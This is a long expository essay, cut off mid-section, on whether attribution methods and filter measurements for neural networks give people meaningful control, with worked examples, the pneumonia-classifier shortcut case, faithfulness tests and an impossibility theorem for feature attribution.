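# Whether machine-generated explanations of neural network decisions give humans meaningful control

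## What would it mean for an explanation to give a person control?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's answers fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rule that a network ends up following, and its makers usually cannot work out that rule from the weights. Networks now help with decisions in medicine, finance, education and law, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, so researchers have built software to explain why a network gave a particular output. Such an explanation may be a score for each part of the input, a measurement of something inside the network, or a reason in ordinary words.

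One hope behind this work is that explanations will let people control networks as well as understand them. A doctor who sees why a network predicted pneumonia could overrule the prediction when the reason is bad, and an engineer could retrain the network. But a person can understand a decision without being able to change it, just as a passenger may know exactly why a bus is heading for the wrong town and have no way to turn it around.

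### How a network turns an input into a score

A neural network is a function f(x, w), where x is the input and w is the set of weights. For an X-ray, x is the brightness of every pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each total (such as setting negative totals to zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. In a network that answers a yes-or-no question, the last layer produces a single total, z, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z to an output score between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability.

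Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network of this kind, with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, or weights, to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The training procedure runs an X-ray through the network and compares the score with the label on that X-ray. If the label is "pneumonia" and the score is p, the error is −ln p, so a score of 0.05 gives an error of about 3.0 and a score of 0.9 an error of about 0.1. The procedure then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the error, and repeats this over many thousands of images. The network can learn any pattern that lowers the error, whether or not it involves the lungs. This includes shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general.

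Image networks find patterns with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each of the nine pixels by the corresponding weight and adds the results. A large total means the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as an edge. Later filters take the totals from earlier ones as input and can match larger things, like a rib or a letter stamped in the corner of the image. Training determines which pattern each filter matches.

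A language model is a network that takes in text and scores each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. People can ask a language model for the reasons behind its answer, and it will produce some. Those reasons come out of the same next-word calculation as the rest of its writing, so they are not guaranteed to describe how it reached the answer.

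### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Zech illustrates the difference in an undated post about the same research, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* He took a network trained on X-rays from one hospital and made heat maps, which colour each region of an image by how far it raised or lowered the score for a disease. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted the heart. Anyone glancing at it would conclude that the network had recognised the enlarged heart the way a radiologist would.

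A second look showed that the map also had high values at the edges of the image and on the word "PORTABLE". Technicians bring portable scanners to patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and many of those patients have heart disease. The explanation that the network had found the heart was therefore convincing but incomplete. A doctor who accepted it would expect the network to do equally well on a scan without the label, and might be wrong.

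### Who wants control, and over what

Four kinds of people have a stake in such a network, and they want different things from an explanation. The developer builds and trains it. The professional, here a radiologist, acts on its output. The person judged, here a patient, is affected by the result. An outside auditor checks it on behalf of a regulator, a court or the public.

People can also intervene at different points. Control over learning is the ability to change what a network is trained to compute, for example by removing a shortcut from the training data. Control over reasoning is the ability to change how a trained network reaches its output on a case. A radiologist who ignores a network's score has neither kind of control. She has changed what happens to the patient, which may be all that matters that day, but the network will process the next X-ray in the same way.

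*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight along similar lines. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an error in a machine-written report. In systemic oversight, a designer watches results over many cases and retrains the system if they get worse. Compliance oversight is the job of people who enforce rules and contracts. Patients do none of this oversight, and appear in the paper's examples only as a source of reports that a hospital's compliance officer might use to demand retraining. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

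### Meaningful human control

Real control is usually called "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. An early use is in the policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013), in which Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. As the phrase spread, people dropped the words "individual attacks". In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, urged anyone using the term to specify whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Governments have still not settled the matter. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on such weapons,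 according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Explanation entered the debate over autonomous weapons early, because a person who approves an attack blindly hardly controls it. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre examined early statements on meaningful human control and concluded that informed action is central to it. The term is now used well beyond weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did.

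Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since the human's whole task may be to press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires that the system respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They express this with "what if" statements. Their example is a network that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but tracked the wrong property, the snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. If shown a husky in the snow, the network would have classified it as a wolf. To satisfy the condition, it would have to answer "wolf" for wolves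 and "husky" for huskies across a wide range of backgrounds, including ones that nobody had photographed.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody means any harm. The same split could arise between an engineer who knows that a network reads scanner labels and a radiologist who signs the report.

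Neither condition guarantees a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and the guilt that goes with it. Nor does either condition mention explanations. Their obvious place is in tracing, as a way for someone to gain the necessary understanding, though they could also help to reveal a failure of tracking, like the snow, before it does damage. (Whether enough testing could do the same work without them is in dispute.)

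### A test in four steps

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of machines and people, so judging a single explanation used by one person requires narrower criteria. The ordering below is not taken from the work discussed above, though its parts resemble ideas found there.

1. The explanation must be faithful.
2. The person must understand it well enough to predict the network, that is, to foresee what it will do with a new input or how its output would change if the input changed.
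3. There must be something the person can change.
4. The change must have the intended effect.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises Sterz and colleagues' requirements for an effective overseer: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk), self-control and fitting intentions. Faithfulness and prediction together make up much of epistemic access, and the last two steps above amount to causal power in practice. An explanation does not supply fitting intentions or self-control, which a radiologist may lack when tired.

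Prediction is a deliberately demanding standard. People often feel they have understood an explanation when they have only found it agreeable, and asking them what the network will do next is a way to tell the difference. The test also allows for control that doesn't come from explanations, as when a developer fixes a network by trying things until one works.

### The pneumonia classifier, step by step

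Zech and colleagues pooled 112,120 X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and set aside part of each collection for testing. They used another 3,807 X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana as an external test. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network would get 1.

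The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The combined score was probably higher because the pneumonia rates differed so much, at 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. (Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and the software that labelled its X-rays also counted cases as positive more readily.) This difference meant a network could score well largely by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

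So the explanation to test for faithfulness is that the network gives some X-rays a high score partly because they carry signs of Mount Sinai. A network could certainly detect such signs. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the network hardly needed the token. The maps divide each image into 49 squares, and in NIH images an average of 35.7 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

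These maps explain the hospital detector, however, not the pneumonia detector, so they prove that the shortcut was available but not that the pneumonia network used it. The maps in Zech's post are more relevant because they explain a network that scored diseases, although it was trained only on NIH X-rays. That network gave one patient a 5% chance of pneumonia, well above the base rate of 1.2%. The lower edges of the image contributed most to that estimate, while two of the most suspicious areas of the lung lowered it. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of images, and Zech and colleagues themselves call heat maps inexact.

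Zech and colleagues got better evidence by testing a prediction. If the network uses which hospital a patient came from, then widening the gap in pneumonia rates between the hospitals should improve its results at the training hospitals but not elsewhere. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each set. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the two hospitals.

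| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The prediction held in both directions. A developer who can run this experiment understands the network well enough to foresee its behaviour, at least on this point, and the experiment is stronger evidence for the explanation than any of the heat maps. A radiologist looking at one map is much less able to foresee what the network will do. Even the researchers had to go through images by hand before they realised that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its portable X-rays with black and white reversed. A network had been using such differences to tell emergency X-rays from ward X-rays without a single error.

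The developer can also balance the pneumonia rates in the training data, add more hospitals, or crop out the metal token. Cropping would probably achieve little, though, when most of the image still identifies the hospital.

Balancing works if she wants test results that hold up elsewhere, since the balanced network did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as at the training hospitals (0.739). The evidence that it improves diagnosis in Indiana is weaker. The balanced network scored higher there than the network trained on the most unbalanced set in which Mount Sinai had the higher pneumonia rate (0.641), but the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the other). The original network, trained on the full and very unbalanced pool, also did better in Indiana than networks trained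 on the NIH or Mount Sinai X-rays alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. Those intervals are wide too, and the pool was larger, but a network that relies on a shortcut may still be the best one available.

A later attempt had clearer success. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to be insensitive to view position (whether the rays passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front). It did better on X-rays from outside hospitals than a classifier with standard training. Such gains need rechecking because the X-rays change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, report that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

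For the other three people, the explanation mostly fails the test at the third step. The radiologist can disregard a score that seems to rest on a scanner label, but she cannot make the network base its score on the lungs instead. A patient whose score went up because a technician brought a portable scanner to the bedside can do nothing about the scanner, and probably never learns that it mattered. The auditor's power depends on the mandate. An auditor with authority to block the network until it passed a test on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data could have caught the problem without a heat map. Zech and colleagues recommend this kind of testing.

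## How is the influence of each input measured?

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input contributed to an output. The heat maps in Zech's post show attributions as colours. A program can compute attributions for almost any trained network, one case at a time, and they are among the most common explanations that people see. But "contributed" can mean several things, and different methods measure different ones.

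The differences are easiest to see in a function small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a network with two inputs computes f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 + 2·x1. When x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, the output is 3·2 + 2·3 = 12. The product x1·x2 is an interaction, meaning the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. Real networks contain many interactions, which cause much of the trouble with attributions.

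### Small changes: the gradient and LIME

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. For x1 the rate is x2 + 2 = 4, and for x2 it is x1 = 3, so the gradient is (4, 3). If x1 rises from 3 to 3.01, the output rises by 0.04. A computer can calculate the gradient for every pixel of an X-ray in little more time than it takes to run the network. The resulting maps tend to look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

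A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in an input. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns a network's total z into a score, is almost flat when z is large. At z = 10, the score is 0.99995 and the gradient is about 0.00005. An input that had pushed z from 0 to 10 on its own would get an attribution near zero. Researchers call this problem saturation.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, covers a wider neighbourhood. It generates many altered copies of the case, runs the network on each, and fits a simple formula, b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2, to the outputs. The fitted values of b1 and b2 are the attributions. In the example they are about 4 and 3, the same as the gradient, provided the alterations to each input are independent and equally likely to go up or down. The two methods differ for the function x³ at x = 0, where the gradient is 0 but LIME gives 3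 if the alterations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.03 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The attribution therefore depends on how far someone decides the neighbourhood should extend.

### Removing an input: occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input with a baseline value, such as zero, and records how far the output falls. With a baseline of (0, 0), removing x1 takes the output from 12 to f(0, 2) = 0, and removing x2 takes it from 12 to f(3, 0) = 6, so the attributions are (12, 6). On an image, occlusion usually slides a grey or black square across the picture and records the fall at each position.

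These attributions add up to 18, which is more than the whole output, because occlusion counts the product x1·x2 twice. The product contributes 6 and disappears when either input is removed. When inputs duplicate each other, the attributions are too small instead. If a network outputs the larger of two inputs and both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both get an attribution of zero. The NIH X-rays have this kind of duplication, since most squares of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. Covering any single square, even the one with the metal token, would probably have made little difference to the hospital detector's output.

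Another problem is that a network may never have been trained on X-rays with grey squares in them, so part of the fall may be a reaction to the square. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if the network was trained on the altered inputs or something like them. By that standard, occlusion fails on most existing networks. The same paper criticizes gradients for describing much smaller changes than people usually have in mind.

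### Sharing out the output: Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a network, start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their real values one at a time, and record how much the output rises at each step. Then average over every possible order. In symbols, the attribution of input i is

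φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The two inputs in the example can be introduced in either order. If x1 goes first, the output rises from 0 to f(3, 0) = 6, and x2 then adds another 6. If x2 goes first, the output stays at f(0, 2) = 0, and x1 then adds 12. The average contribution is (6 + 12)/2 = 9 for x1 and (6 + 0)/2 = 3 for x2.

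The results, (9, 3), add up to 12, which is the output minus the baseline's output. Shapley values always add up in this way, a property called completeness. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built a method called SHAP on Shapley values and showed that only one complete attribution has a certain set of desirable properties. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires 128 combinations for seven inputs and more than a million for twenty. An image has thousands of pixels, so software estimates the values instead. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes one such estimation method, Kernel SHAP, as a combination of LIME's linear fit with Shapley values.

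Integrated gradients also share out the difference from the baseline, but by a different route. The method moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has travelled:

IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), the inputs are 3α and 2α. The gradient for x1 is 2α + 2, which averages 3, and 3 × 3 = 9. The gradient for x2 is 3α, which averages 1.5, and 2 × 1.5 = 3. The result is (9, 3) again, though the two methods don't always agree. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) and integrated gradients are (2/3, 1/3). Integrated gradients avoid saturation. The input that pushed z from 0 to 10 gets an attribution of 0.49995, the whole rise in the score.

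*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients and claimed that the method was unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to that claim, and gives four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. Proving that only one method has certain properties does not show that someone who wants to predict or change the network needs those properties.

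The attributions (9, 3) do not show that the inputs interact. The term 2·x1 contributes 6, which goes entirely to x1, and the interaction contributes another 6, which both methods split evenly. A network that computed 3·x1 + 1.5·x2 would have no interaction, yet it would give the same output and attributions for this case. If x1 then fell to zero, f would output 0 and the other network would output 3. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* states that it does not address interactions between inputs.

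One remedy is to report interactions separately, which here would give 6 for x1, 0 for x2 and 6 for the pair. In a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg on the limits of this approach. Extended Shapley values recover a function exactly if they include interactions among as many inputs as the function's largest interaction. But twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, and a list that long is useless as an explanation. Ordinary SHAP averages over all the combinations instead of listing them.

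### Why the baseline matters

The table shows how the attributions change when the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

| Method | What the numbers measure | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change for a very small change in one input | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| LIME | Slope of the best linear fit nearby | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Occlusion | Fall in output when one input returns to the baseline | (12, 6) | (8, 3) |
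| Shapley values | Share of the difference from the baseline output, averaged over orders | (9, 3) | (7, 2) |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the difference from the baseline output, along a straight line | (9, 3) | (7, 2) |

Both columns use the same function and the same case, but f(1, 1) = 3, so the baseline (1, 1) leaves 9 to divide between the inputs instead of 12. The pair (9, 3) explains why the output is 12 rather than 0, and (7, 2) explains why it is 12 rather than 3, so neither is more correct. The explanation of a loan rejection depends on the baseline in the same way. If the baseline is the average applicant and the rejected applicant has an average income, income may get little or no credit for the rejection. If the baseline is an applicant who was only just accepted, income may be the main reason.

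Integrated gradients measures influence relative to a baseline, which for images is often a black picture. The formula multiplies by xi − x′i, the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value, so a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the network depends on it. Air-filled lung is dark on an ordinary chest X-ray, so it tends to receive a low attribution with this baseline. On the portable X-rays that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored with black and white reversed, the same lung would be bright and could receive a much higher attribution.

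Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other baselines, including the average of the data, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image. Users of Shapley values also have to decide what it means for an input to be absent. They can replace it with a value from any other case, or only with values that fit the remaining inputs. The two choices give different Shapley values unless the inputs are statistically independent. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions like these, and want researchers to report them with every heat map.

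### Randomisation tests

An attribution should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heat maps as they went. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot describe what the original network had learned. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

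The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, a method that works with a network's internal filters. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. This failure is hard to spot by eye because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

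After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map, but positive and negative attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when signs were included. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies by xi − x′i, which reproduces the shape of the picture in the map whatever the weights are.

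Later work made these tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated them with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that a network still preserves some of the input's structure after randomisation, so similarity scores can stay high for reasons unrelated to the attribution method.

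The result of a randomisation test also depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a network for medical images and found that, by one measure, one type of map made before and after randomisation had a similarity of 0.963 out of 1. But the maps shared only 10.9% of their most important patches, about the 10% expected by chance. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the test on 40 images with a network that detects crop diseases. SmoothGrad's maps kept a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after randomisation of the final layer, and 0.81 after randomisation of the block before it as well. The correlations for Grad-CAM fell to 0.39 and 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues had seen SmoothGrad's maps change substantially when they shuffled the labels, so it seems unwise to assume that a method that does well on one network and one test will do well on others.

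Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful. A map that passes depends on the weights, as any faithful map must, but it can still mislead.

### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often apply several attribution methods to the same case. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

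Krishna and colleagues compared six methods of measuring influence on tables, text and images. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they listed the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. For images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

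Some disagreement follows from the definitions. If the case in the worked example were (5, 2) instead of (3, 2), the gradient would be (4, 5), with x2 more important, and Shapley values would be (15, 5), with x1 more important. Both would be correct, because a small increase in x2 would raise the output faster, while x1 accounts for more of the output's distance from zero. On data about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and that integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input, but that methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This split roughly matches the difference between measuring the effect of small changes and dividing a total among the inputs.

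Few users choose a method according to the question they want to answer. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring one were general, such as the method having a more recent paper or a better theory, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

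Tests of faithfulness give conflicting results. The best-known test, deletion, removes the most important pixels first and checks how quickly the score falls. Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, called the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They also proved that this happens even in the simplest case, a linear function. If the test replaces inputs with zero, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods. If it adds random noise instead, the best are the size of the gradient and SmoothGrad.

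*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a credit network gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.9. Having missed payments or high debt adds 0.6 (she has both, but either would be enough), and a short credit history adds 0.3. The bank may print only one reason. One of the measures, sufficiency, is how much of the score remains when only the printed reason is kept. It favours missed payments, which leave 0.6, over the short history, which leaves 0.3. Another, comprehensiveness, is how far the score falls when the printed reason is removed. It favours the short history, because removing that lowers the score by 0.3, while removing the missed payments leaves it at 0.9 because of the high debt. The paper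 argues that the choice between such measures has to be based on the purpose of the explanation and cannot be a neutral matter of measurement.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) found a similar tie in networks that plan delivery routes. The gradient, integrated gradients and a third method scored almost equally well when the test altered the inputs they ranked highest, yet they highlighted different kinds of input. A good score on such a test therefore does not show which explanation of the network is correct.

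Attributions can also vary because the networks vary. *Signal or noise?* studied networks that classify heart traces and found an average correlation of 0.52 between the attributions of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The study treats this as a flaw in the attribution methods, but equally accurate networks may reach their answers differently, in which case faithful attributions should differ too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" cannot mean adding up to a total here, since a ranking has no total. A doctor hoping to learn about heart disease from the traces also can't tell from the highlighting whether a wave matters for its height, its shape or its timing.

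A faithful attribution can also point to an input that has no connection with the disease. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference, and a second records only the interference. A good network would subtract the second reading from the first, so it relies on the second reading even though that reading on its own has no statistical link to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises the gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients for assigning importance to inputs like this. The attribution is correct for a developer who wants to know what the network uses, but it would mislead a doctor who took it for a sign of illness.

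### The impossibility theorem

If an attribution method has the completeness property, the sign of an input's attribution does not reliably show whether raising that input would raise or lower the output. For example, the single-input networks f = x and g = 3x − 2x² both output 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, so any such method must give the input an attribution of 1 in each. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1, so raising x slightly would raise f and lower g.

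An input with an attribution of zero can still affect the output. The function h = |x − 0.5| + 0.5 equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the input's attribution at x = 1, relative to x = 0, is 0. But a small increase in x from 1 increases h by the same amount.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, prove that such examples are unavoidable. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would have got from its own function alone. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

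- The input can vary continuously around the case, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A black image is normally far enough away.
- The network could be any member of a rich class, one that contains functions with the local behaviour in question and simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the case and any number, some network in the class behaves that way and has that number as the input's attribution. This is because completeness makes the attribution depend on the output at the baseline, and a function can change closer to the baseline while staying the same near the case.

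So no rule for reading attributions can be reliable for the whole class. Let a be the rule's lowest chance of being right among networks where raising the input raises the output, and let b be its lowest chance among networks where raising the input lowers the output. The theorem is that a + b ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives a = b = 0.5, so in this sense reading the attribution is no better than tossing a coin. The same limit applies to judging whether the network is at all sensitive to an input such as a watermark on an X-ray.

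This is a result about worst cases, and one could object that training rarely produces networks so awkward. Bilodeau and colleagues have two answers. For one very simple family of functions, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved individual inputs up and down by as much as 10% of their range, and checked whether attributions predicted what happened. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. (The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate input, which is a severe test, since people usually care about whole regions.)

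*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness inside a language model. It compared the attributions for 116 internal features with the effect of changing each feature's value. The size of an attribution correlated weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28), and its sign had no detectable relation to the effect's direction. The experiment tested internal features rather than inputs, so it supports the theorem only indirectly.

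Despite the theorem, SHAP still divides up the difference from a baseline, as it is defined to do. Someone who knows more about the network, for instance that it is linear, can also safely draw conclusions about its behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which is 1 for f and −1 for g and so gives the correct direction for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to an input if the changes are small enough, but how small depends on the network. The gradient of g at x = 1 is negative, which implies that lowering x will raise the output. It does so until x = 0.75, where g peaks at 1.125. The output is back to 1 at x = 0.5 and is below 1 for smaller x.

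### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues respond to the problem by stating the question precisely and then running the network to answer it. Someone who wants to know whether raising x from 1 to 1.1 would raise g can compute g(1.1) = 0.88 and see that it would not, without needing an attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to answer questions that cover a range of changes. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing an input by up to δ can ever move the output by ε or more, and the output never changes by more than L per unit of input. Trying n random values then detects the sensitivity with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n, and never gives a false positive. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough to detect it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a watermark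 of ten pixels that can all vary together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The user also has to know L, and a useful value may be hard to obtain for a large network.

Many practical questions take much less work to answer than that. A developer who suspects that a pneumonia network relies on the word "PORTABLE" can erase it from a few hundred X-rays, run the network again and compare the scores. As with occlusion, the edited images may differ slightly from those the network was trained on, but she can check whether this matters by erasing a similar patch elsewhere. If the scores fall only when the word is erased, she can predict how the word will affect the score of the next X-ray that has it, which she couldn't do with a heat map alone.

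A developer first has to think of what to test, and no list of obvious tests would have included the reversed black and white of the emergency department's X-rays. Attributions may be most useful for suggesting what to test. The bright patch over "PORTABLE" in Zech's heat map gave a developer a reason to erase the word and see whether the output changes, though it did not prove that the network relied on the word.

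## How is the influence of internal filters measured?

Attributions connect a network's output to its input without showing the calculation in between. To study that calculation, researchers measure the network's units, which are filters or single neurons. A neuron computes one weighted total and applies the layer's simple rule to it. The result is the unit's activation. A filter has one activation for every position in the image.

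A person can measure what a filter responds to (which pictures make its activation high) or what it causes (how the output would change if the activation changed). These measurements can give quite different results. Suppose a filter in a pneumonia network has a high activation wherever an X-ray shows the metal token in the corner, but the next layer multiplies that activation by zero. The filter then has no effect on any diagnosis, even though it detects tokens perfectly.

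### What a filter responds to

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for what filters respond to. They assembled a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to single pixels, so a program can look up exactly which part of a picture is a lamp. The method then takes three steps for each filter:

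1. Run the network on the whole collection and record the filter's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed. The positions above it are the filter's region in each image.
3. Enlarge the region to the size of the image and compare it with the labelled region for each concept.

The comparison produces an overlap score, known as intersection over union:

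IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

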